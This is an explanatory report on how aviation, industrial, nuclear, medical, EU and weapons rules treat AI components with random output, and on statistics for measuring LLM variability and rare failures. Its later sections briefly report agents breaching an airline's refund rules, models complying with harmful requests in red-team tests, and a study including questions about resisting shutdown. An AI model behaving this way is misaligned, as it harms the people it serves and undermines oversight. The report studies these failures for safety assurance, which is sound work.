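The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which developers train in advance and then leave unchanged, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. These require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but leave the choice of technique to the designer. Each retrained version must go through safety assurance again. Learning AI may need new regulations, because nobody can approve each version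 of a system that is always changing.

An LLM that samples its outputs fits neither of the FAA's descriptions. Its weights stay fixed in service, like those of learned AI, but the FAA describes learned AI algorithms as "fixed and deterministic", and sampling is random. Elsewhere, the FAA suggests looking for test methods compatible with the stochastic (partly random) nature of AI. It seems to have separated the two categories with retraining in mind, and it remains unclear how to classify an LLM that samples.

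Developers can also use randomness before the aircraft takes off. ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, uses weighted risk models, which the FAA attributes to machine learning, in place of rules that engineers had built around particular scenarios. Developers optimised its logic against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In flight, the equipment looks up the result in stored tables, so the pilot's advice comes from a fixed calculation.

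The FAA's main problem with learned systems is traceability, which removing sampling would not solve. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement that explains it, but the thousands of numbers in a neural network have no such explanation. The FAA calls its existing software guidance inadequate for them and plans to gain experience in lower-risk applications. On a small drone, for instance, it suggests that Level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

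*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) analyses the Level D objectives one by one and concludes that such systems could enter service without new regulations. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The two are compatible because the first concerns functions whose failure has minor effects. Its argument, even if correct, doesn't extend to a neural network that lands an airliner.

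Europe has more detailed proposals, but they are not yet general law. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal is to apply them to particular parts of aviation, and generative AI will be addressed later. In June 2026, EASA added draft guidance on other techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), and on operations with no human present. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which bind the applicant. It writes these requirements for a single product when the general rules do not cover it.

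EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within declared operating limits. It expects robustness tests, version control, and monitoring after deployment. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since operators may trust a system too much or too little. A developer would struggle to supply such evidence for an LLM in a cockpit, mainly because of the range of possible inputs and, to a lesser extent, because of sampling.

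### Functional safety in numbers

Outside aviation, many industries work from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as a device that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why this field uses numerical limits. Risk is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so if engineers cannot change the severity, they limit the risk by limiting the frequency. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for how often dangerous failures may occur.

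| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour amounts to one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. Aviation regulators' guidance for large aircraft sets similar limits of about one failure with catastrophic effects per billion flight hours and one with hazardous effects per ten million.

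Systems A and B from the previous section are each right 90% of the time. If all their errors were dangerous, neither would reach even SIL 1, which requires a failure probability below 0.1. A majority vote over five independent runs of system B fails about 0.9% of the time, which is within the band for SIL 2.

The developer of system B still could not claim SIL 2 based on that calculation. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from physical wear and occur at unpredictable times, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and can be eliminated only by changing the design. Engineers calculate probabilities for random hardware failures. Software failures count as systematic, so for software the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. DO-178C takes the same approach and states that engineers should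 not interpret a software level as a failure rate.

Sampling fits this division badly. Suppose an LLM recommends an overdose on 2% of runs. The cause lies in the design, as with a programming mistake, but the error is intermittent, like a hardware fault. An assessor would probably treat it as systematic because it arises in software, and so would give little weight to the 2% figure, however carefully it was measured. Predictable behaviour is also one of the standard's criteria for software design.

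A table of techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. People sometimes cite this entry as a ban on AI, but it covers only that use, and a developer may still choose the technique by giving reasons that the assessor accepts. The same table discourages software that reconfigures itself while running, evidently out of concern about behaviour that changes in service.

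ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with AI in cars and builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, and for its most demanding category it sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, as with the Cruise car that ran into the back of a bus. ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to learned systems and sets requirements for the training data, the tests, monitoring on the road and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. All three are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. A car maker could use a component with some randomness if the evidence covered its effects, though it would need a good reason to prefer one.

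### Nuclear plants

Nuclear safety rules come closest to demanding determinism. In its 2016 review standard for the NuScale small reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists predictability and repeatability among the basic principles for control systems. Reviewers check that a safety system produces the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs, within defined response times. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide SSG-39, also published in 2016, defines deterministic behaviour in nearly the same way. It treats timing as a separate property, which requires a guaranteed minimum and maximum delay between a signal and the response.

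These documents are guidance, but an applicant who departs from the American review standard has to justify the alternative. A reactor protection system also loses little by meeting the demand, because its task doesn't call for creative answers. It compares a modest number of measurements, such as temperature and pressure, with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if the measurements cross those limits.

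A component that drew a new random sample on each demand would fail the repeatability check. One that used a pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed might formally pass, but reviewers would still ask what the generator was for. These requirements do not apply to an LLM that searches maintenance records in the plant's office, unless its answers feed into a safety function.

### Medical devices

Before selling a new medical device that carries appreciable risk, an American manufacturer usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective, or that it is at least as safe and effective as one already on the market. The law does not prohibit variable output. The FDA weighs a device's benefit against the harm it may do, so a device with variable output could pass if its manufacturer showed that even the worse outputs were acceptable.

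The FDA set out its concerns about generative AI in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, a paper for a November 2024 advisory committee meeting. The concerns include fabricated output and the difficulty of controlling a device built on another company's model, which that company may change. The paper was a basis for discussion and imposed no requirements.

The FDA has gone further on changes to a device after approval. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a predetermined change control plan, and in December 2024 the FDA published guidance on such plans for AI. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and their likely effects. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months and release a new version only if it still finds at least 95%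 of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan would not cover a supplier replacing the underlying model without notice. The guidance covers changes between versions, but the FDA still judges variation between runs of the same version by the general test of safety and effectiveness.

The pharmacist's LLM may be exempt from all of these requirements. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. If the LLM qualified, the hospital would have to decide for itself how much variation to allow.

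### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general law on randomness in safety-related AI. It covers high-risk AI systems, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

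The words "in those respects" tie "consistently" to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the requirement does not demand repeatable outputs. A system whose answers vary still has consistent accuracy if it is right 98% of the time both this year and next. This kind of consistency resembles what Joshi and colleagues call distributional reproducibility. A deterministic system whose accuracy fell from 98% to 90% as its inputs changed would have more difficulty meeting the requirement.

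Providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so they have to work out what is appropriate from the system's purpose and the state of the art, with help from European standards where they exist. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. "Inconsistencies" could cover contradictory answers to the same question, so providers of a sampling LLM for a high-risk use should be ready to justify the sampling. The Act allows systems that learn after sale, but providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs and reinforce the bias.

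None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses that the Act lists, but the EU postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly in response. The Act excludes systems built solely for military purposes.

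### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its 2021 position describes unpredictable weapons as those designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Like Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI, the ban on these weapons would restrict unpredictability rather than randomness.

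If an autonomous weapon searched a small stretch of open sea along a random path and attacked only one type of warship, its operator could foresee its effects fairly well. But a weapon that identified targets with a poorly understood neural network could fall under the ban even if it were deterministic, always responding the same way to the same image.

No binding treaty on autonomous weapons exists. At the latest round of UN talks, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, which 163 states had called for in a UN resolution the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*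 reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules. The talks run by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

Existing law still applies in the meantime, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who cannot foresee, for whatever reason, what a weapon will hit may be unable to do any of these.

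### The rules compared

The last column shows how each document most likely applies to a component whose output varies randomly between runs. A regulator might judge a particular product differently.

| Domain | Document | Legal force | What it restricts | Could a randomised component comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | CISA and ASD’s ACSC, December 2025 | Guidance | Unreliable or fabricated output in safety decisions; AI control without a human in the loop | Yes, outside safety decisions. An LLM that makes safety decisions goes against the advice with or without sampling |
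| Aircraft software | DO-178C | Voluntary standard that regulators accept as a means of compliance | Behaviour that developers cannot specify and verify | Yes, if the requirements define the randomness, as with ADS-B |
| US aviation | FAA roadmap, 2024 | Plan, not binding | Mainly learning in service | Unclear for a fixed model that samples |
| EU aviation | EASA proposals, 2025–2026 | Not binding, except through special conditions for one product | Lack of evidence for safe performance within declared limits | Possibly; rules for generative AI come later |
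| Electronic safety functions | IEC 61508, 2010 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Dangerous failures; weak development methods | Difficult at higher levels, where the developer must justify unusual techniques |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Unacceptable risk from errors of AI systems | Yes, with evidence that covers the variation |
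| Nuclear protection systems | US review standard and SSG-39, both 2016 | Guidance; US applicants must justify departures | Different outputs for the same sequence of inputs | No, if it samples afresh on each demand |
| US medical devices | Device law and FDA guidance on planned changes, 2024 | The law binds; the guidance does not | Insufficient safety or effectiveness; unapproved significant changes | Yes, if the benefits outweigh the risks across its outputs |
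| High-risk AI in the EU | AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Inadequate or unsteady accuracy and robustness; harmful feedback loops | Yes, if accuracy is adequate and stays steady |
| Autonomous weapons | ICRC proposal | None; UN talks continue to 2028 | Unpredictable effects; direct targeting of people | Yes, if people can predict its effects and it does not target people |

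## How to measure variability and test for rare failures

Most of these documents address how often a system fails, so a developer who wants to use a model with variable output has to measure its failure rate. Running one case many times shows how much the output varies. Estimating the failure rate in service requires many different cases, and estimating the lowest rates requires more than anyone can run.

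### Deciding what counts as the same result

Two outputs can match in their text, in their meaning or in the action that follows. Suppose the pharmacist's LLM replies "Give 5 mg twice daily" on one run and "The patient should take 5 mg every twelve hours" on another. The wording differs, but the dose is the same. If the LLM replies "Give 50 mg twice daily" on a third run, the text differs from the first reply by only one digit, but the dose is ten times as large.

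Comparing texts takes little computation. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two outputs share by the number that appear in either. The similarity between "Give 5 mg twice daily" and its harmless paraphrase is 2/12, or 0.17. Between the same reply and the overdose, it is 4/6, or 0.67, so the overdose scores as the smaller change. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, used Jaccard similarity on two small models and acknowledges that it counts paraphrases as variation and can miss subtle changes of meaning. Nicholson still calls such measures a conservative lower bound on variation, but they cannot be one if paraphrases inflate them. Atil and colleagues instead report how often runs agree word for word and how often they agree on the final answer.

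For an agent that writes prescriptions into a patient's record, the entry it makes matters most. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps leading to the result, checking whether runs use the same types of action and in the same order. An agent that always checks allergies and kidney function, but in varying order, would score well on types of action and badly on order.

If another LLM judges whether answers are right, variation in its verdicts affects the results. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, separates the judge's variation from the assistant's by running each of 213 scenarios five times and having the judge score every run three times. Differences between scores for the same run must come from the judge. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents for industrial maintenance, averages five verdicts on each run, which reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic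 ones.

### Fixing the conditions and repeating each case

The tester then has to hold everything else constant, or at least record it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists sources of variation outside the model, including ambiguous instructions, faulty tools, overloaded services, time limits and loose scoring rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the prompts, tools, memory, versions, budget and outcome of every run. The tester must also undo the effects of each run before the next, because an agent that cancelled an order on its first run can't cancel it again on its second.

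Testers also need a rule for counting runs that end in an error message. Mustahsan and colleagues counted them as wrong answers, while Nicholson left them out. If 5 of 100 runs time out and 90 are right, the success rate is 90% when timeouts count as wrong and 94.7% when they are left out. The lower figure is usually the relevant one where safety matters, because the operator needed an answer and didn't get one.

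Tests should use the same settings the system will use in service. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and caution that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that are most accurate at a higher temperature.

The number of repeats needed depends on what the tester is looking for. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment that checked whether a small open model would refuse prompts, running each prompt under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. A single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 on about 7.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs disagreed on 5%. But a majority is a lenient standard for safety, since a prompt that draws a harmful reply on 3 of 20 runs still counts as refused. A case that fails on one run in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 4% chance of passing 30.

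Repeats also use up runs that could have gone to new cases. Mustahsan and colleagues give the uncertainty of an estimated success rate as

variance of the estimate = B/n + W/(n × T)

where n is the number of cases, T the number of runs per case, B the variance between cases and W the variance between runs of the same case. With 400 runs to spend and B five times as large as W, testing 100 cases four times gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten cases 40 times. (They also print a simpler formula that treats all runs as independent. It would rate the two plans as equally precise, so testers should avoid it.) The most precise plan of all is to run 400 cases once each, but then the tester learns nothing about consistency.

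### Success rates, case by case

The tester should work out the success rate of each case before averaging anything. Two measures can then summarize the results. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the cases. The table works through three cases with k = 4 and adds a consistency score.

| Success rate p | pass@4 | pass^4 | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
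|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.656 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Average: 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Raising the average success rate to the fourth power gives 0.41 instead of 0.57. That would be correct only if every case had a success rate of 0.8. Here one case never fails, and it alone adds 0.33 to pass^4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is never lower than the average raised to the power k, and treats a large gap between the two as a warning that the runs are not all alike. The gap can be large in practice. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of one set of customer-service tasks on a single run in 2024 and 25% on all of eight runs, whereas 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

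*τ-bench* (2024), the source of those tasks, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every run affects someone. pass@k is more suitable when a check can identify a successful attempt, as with computer code. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of cases that never fail. In the table's example, pass^k falls to 0.34 at k = 50.

A tester who has seen 9 successes in 10 runs might estimate pass^4 as 0.9⁴, or 0.656, but this method gives too high a figure on average. *τ-bench* counts groups of runs instead. Ten runs contain 210 different groups of four, and 126 of those contain no failure, so the estimate is 126/210, or 0.60. With c successes in n runs, the general formulas are

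pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

The consistency score in the last column is the outcome consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues. If a case succeeds on a fraction p of runs, the variance of its yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score, (2p − 1)². The score falls quickly as p drops below 1. A case that succeeds on 80% of runs scores only 0.36, and an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts scores 0.04.

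Consistent failure also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. A case with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but because of chance, its score averages 0.2 when calculated from five runs and 0.5 when calculated from two. Testers should therefore compare scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues prefer the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), the share of the variance that lies between cases. They advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if this figure rises too. This advice is too strict, because a system that succeeds on 99.9% of runs in every case has no variance between cases and scores 0, although it is almost perfectly consistent.

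### Splitting the error

None of these pass-or-fail measures records how wrong an answer is. A model that always fails scores 1 for consistency even if it gives a different wrong dose each time. When the output is a number, the average squared error splits exactly into a systematic part and a part that changes from run to run:

average squared error = (average output − right answer)² + variance of the outputs

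Suppose the right dose is 10 mg and a model gives 12, 12, 14 and 14 mg on four runs. The average output is 13 mg, so the systematic part of the mean squared error is 3², or 9. Each output is 1 mg from that average, so the variance is 1 and the total error is 10. Another model gives 6, 8, 12 and 14 mg. Its average is exactly right, but its variance is 10, so its total error is also 10. Averaging many runs would bring the second model close to the right dose but leave the first about 3 mg too high. A patient who receives the dose from a single run could get 14 mg from either model.

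In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply splits of this kind to a fixed model over repeated runs, usually at least 30 per question. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 10% for the model that averages 13 mg and 100% for the other. In their multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from run to run, so the variance there comes partly from changes in the input. The split also requires a right answer to measure from, so for open-ended questions they could report only the variance.

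With pass-or-fail scoring, the error for a case with success rate p has a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a variance, p(1 − p), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. For the three cases in the table, the variances sum to 0.34 and the failure rates to 0.60, so about 57% of the error comes from variation between runs.

### Varying the wording

The tester should first run the same input several times and measure how much the answers vary, and only then reword it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the wording or the sampling changed the answer. Each new wording needs several runs for the same reason. Someone who knows the subject should also check that the rewording keeps the meaning.

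Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM write five paraphrases of each instruction and divided the accuracy on the paraphrases by the accuracy on the originals. This ratio doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. If rewording makes ten cases fail and ten others succeed, the ratio is 1, although 20 results have changed.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare an agent's results under different settings. The test counts the changes in each direction. If 15 cases get worse and 5 get better, the statistic is (|15 − 5| − 1)²/(15 + 5), or 4.05, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, 3.84. If 10 get worse and 10 get better, the statistic is almost zero, because the test only measures whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. A report on the effect of wording should therefore also state how many cases changed.

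### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that the LLM gives a dangerous answer less than 1% of the time, and 300 independent test questions produce none. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the clean result even less likely, so the tester can put the upper limit at 1% with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives

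p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and supporting 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

The 95% describes the test method. Among systems with a true failure rate of 1%, about one in twenty would get through 300 trials without a failure by luck. This does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

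According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, but this doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15%, which would still allow 1,500 failures a day in a service that handles a million daily requests.

To support the same 1%, the tester needs about 475 trials in total if one fails and about 630 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact version of this calculation to learned controllers, suggests adding trials only while the results remain promising. That saves effort but gives the system extra chances to pass, so the tester has to tighten the limit. If a tester plans 300 trials and adds 175 when exactly one fails, a system with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

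A clean result is even weaker evidence that a model has improved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complies with 1 in 1,000 such requests has a 59% chance of complying with none of the 520, and a model that complies half as often has a 77% chance. One clean pass would therefore add almost no support to a developer's claim to have halved the rate.

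Some methods need fewer runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply on 50 of 500 runs, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those replies, the estimate for the original is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model and shifts runs towards partial replies that seem likely to end in failure. This method reads the model's internal state, which customers of commercial services can't see. Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output can mislead the tester. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*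 (2026), such a search often finds nothing for the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero.

### Repeated runs are no substitute for new inputs

The rule of three assumes every trial is an independent draw from the conditions the system will meet in service. Suppose a system always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. A tester who tries 300 inputs drawn at random has a 95% chance of finding a failure. A tester who tries ten inputs 30 times each also makes 300 runs, but has only a 10% chance.

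A deterministic system doesn't need repeated runs on the same input, because they would all give the same result, but the tester still needs 300 different inputs to support a 1% limit on the failure rate. A system that samples also needs 300 inputs, with one run on each, because each trial then includes both the choice of input and the random draw.

It is hard to draw test inputs in the proportions that occur in service. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the tester must know accurately how often each kind of input arises, reproduce the environment faithfully and reliably recognise wrong answers. If 2% of a hospital's questions concern newborn babies and the test set includes none, 300 trials without a failure give no evidence about how the system handles those questions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the same operating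 system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

### Where testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

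Testing is more practical for systems that people consult rarely and that answer quickly. Butler and Finelli estimate that testing would take 1.3 years if a system received one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second. An LLM that advises a hospital ward is closer to such a system than to a flight controller, but somebody has to judge its answers. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each of 300,000 answers would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

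Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit from a different starting point. If a system has run for t hours without failure, and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000.

Finding and repairing faults helps less as testing goes on, because the common faults turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to restart the count of failure-free hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4, but another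 states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Airliners nevertheless reach such levels, because engineers also understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have examined a system's design and are 95% sure it contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Regulators could then allow a few aircraft into service and use each failure-free year as evidence for the next. This reasoning can't yet be applied to LLMs because they are still too opaque.

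Not every safety-critical use needs such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk if human surgeons fail often enough. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists miss one dangerous drug interaction in 100. To support the claim that an LLM misses fewer than one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 representative test cases with no misses, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

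## How much current systems vary

AI agents sometimes get different results when they repeat a task, even when testers switch off sampling in the models that allow it. In a 2026 test of 15 models, two runs of the same task ended differently 10% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. But an agent that failed a task usually failed it again on another attempt, so most failures came from systematic error.

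### Fifteen models, five runs each

These percentages follow from results that Rabanser and colleagues obtained with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to 2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks and attempted every task five times.

The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, open files and reason over several steps. Only the final answer is graded, and it must match the correct answer exactly. If one run passes and another fails, the answer, or occasionally just its format, has changed. The second set comes from τ-bench, in which agents refund tickets and change bookings for an airline's customers. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

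The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, did not offer the setting and ran on their providers' defaults, so some of the variation in those models may come from sampling. Web pages can also change between runs, so the input on the GAIA benchmark was not always identical.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the online results page for GAIA, gives 15 agents consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 means that every task ended the same way all five times. The table shows six of these agents, identified by their accuracy. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

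| Accuracy | Consistency score | Two runs of a task end differently | After a success, another run fails | After a failure, another run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% | 6% | 24% |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 10% | 7% | 16% |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% | 20% | 34% |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 26% | 38% | 20% |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 11% | 22% | 8% |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 10% | 39% | 6% |

(With five runs per task, the third column is 0.625 times the gap between the score and 1. Half of that, divided by the success rate, gives the fourth column. Dividing it by the failure rate gives the fifth.)

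The most accurate agent and the least accurate one have the same consistency score, but they differ in how often they fail a task they have already solved once. The most accurate agent fails on another run 6% of the time, and the least accurate fails 39% of the time. The least accurate agent's consistency score is high because it fails most tasks on every run.

The last column shows how much a second attempt would help. The most accurate agent would repeat about three quarters of its failures, and even the 62.8% agent, which gains the most, would repeat about two thirds. Someone would also have to notice the first failure, because agents rarely detect their own wrong answers.

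### Bigger models are not always steadier

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their behaviour varies more. That may be right, but the scoring also favours weak models. An agent that succeeds on 12.9% of runs cannot have a true consistency score below about 0.55, however its successes are spread over the tasks, whereas one that succeeds on half its runs could score 0. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one isn't entirely independent. Reasoning models were generally more consistent than other models on GAIA, but the difference was not significant on τ-bench.

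The agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they used. On GAIA, consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for action types and from 0.53 to 0.79 for action order. The scores for the cost and duration of a run correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 26% to 62% of the average, so an agent that takes a minute on average might have a standard deviation of 16 to 37 seconds. This variation makes budgeting harder in an office, but it could matter more where a correct answer is useless after a deadline.

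Rewording the instructions exposed weaknesses that repeated runs had missed. Two agents had the same consistency score of 0.84 across repeated runs, but on paraphrased instructions one kept 96% of its accuracy and the other kept only 77%, which would take it from 68.5% to about 53%.

Consistent agents were not necessarily predictable either. After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For the most accurate agent on GAIA, the chance that a success received a higher rating than a failure was only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance level. The best agents on this measure reached 0.80. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no use for identifying which tasks they had failed.

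Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. The name "reliability" can mislead because the score leaves out how often the agent succeeds. On GAIA, agents with accuracies of 76.2%, 54.7% and 25.7% all score 0.82. Someone choosing an agent for a hospital would need to check its accuracy first. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but the overall reliability score improved only slightly.

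Safety is scored separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average score. The newest models broke the airline's rules less often than older ones, and the most common breaches were wrong refunds or charges. A test that runs each case only once can easily miss a rare harmful output.

These numbers may not apply to safety-critical uses. Rabanser and colleagues tested only two kinds of office task, with one set of connecting software for each, and other software might give different results. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points. However, faulty answer keys probably don't explain the inconsistency, because removing the 24 flawed tasks raised every model's accuracy but did not reliably make the agents more consistent.

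### Longer reasoning and errors that change

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often results changed. Hägele and colleagues found that such changes account for a larger share of a model's error as it reasons for longer. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so all the models are now more than a year old.

The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave, for example when someone wants to shut it down. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which of a project's automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose a repair has four tests. One model always passes the first three and fails the fourth. Another always passes the first two, then passes either the third or the fourth with equal probability.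 Both fail a quarter of the tests on every run. All of the first model's error is systematic, while half of the second model's error comes from variation between runs.

The researchers first sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average. Questions with longer reasoning had a larger share of error from variation in every setting, including multiple-choice answers, software repairs and safety questions. Most of the exact values are in charts. The slopes differ. On software repairs, o3-mini's share started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

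Models reason for longer about harder questions, so this comparison cannot separate length from difficulty. A second comparison is better evidence because it compares runs on the same question. The researchers split the runs for each science question at the median length of reasoning, and the runs for each software repair at the median number of actions. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variation accounted for a substantially larger share of their error.

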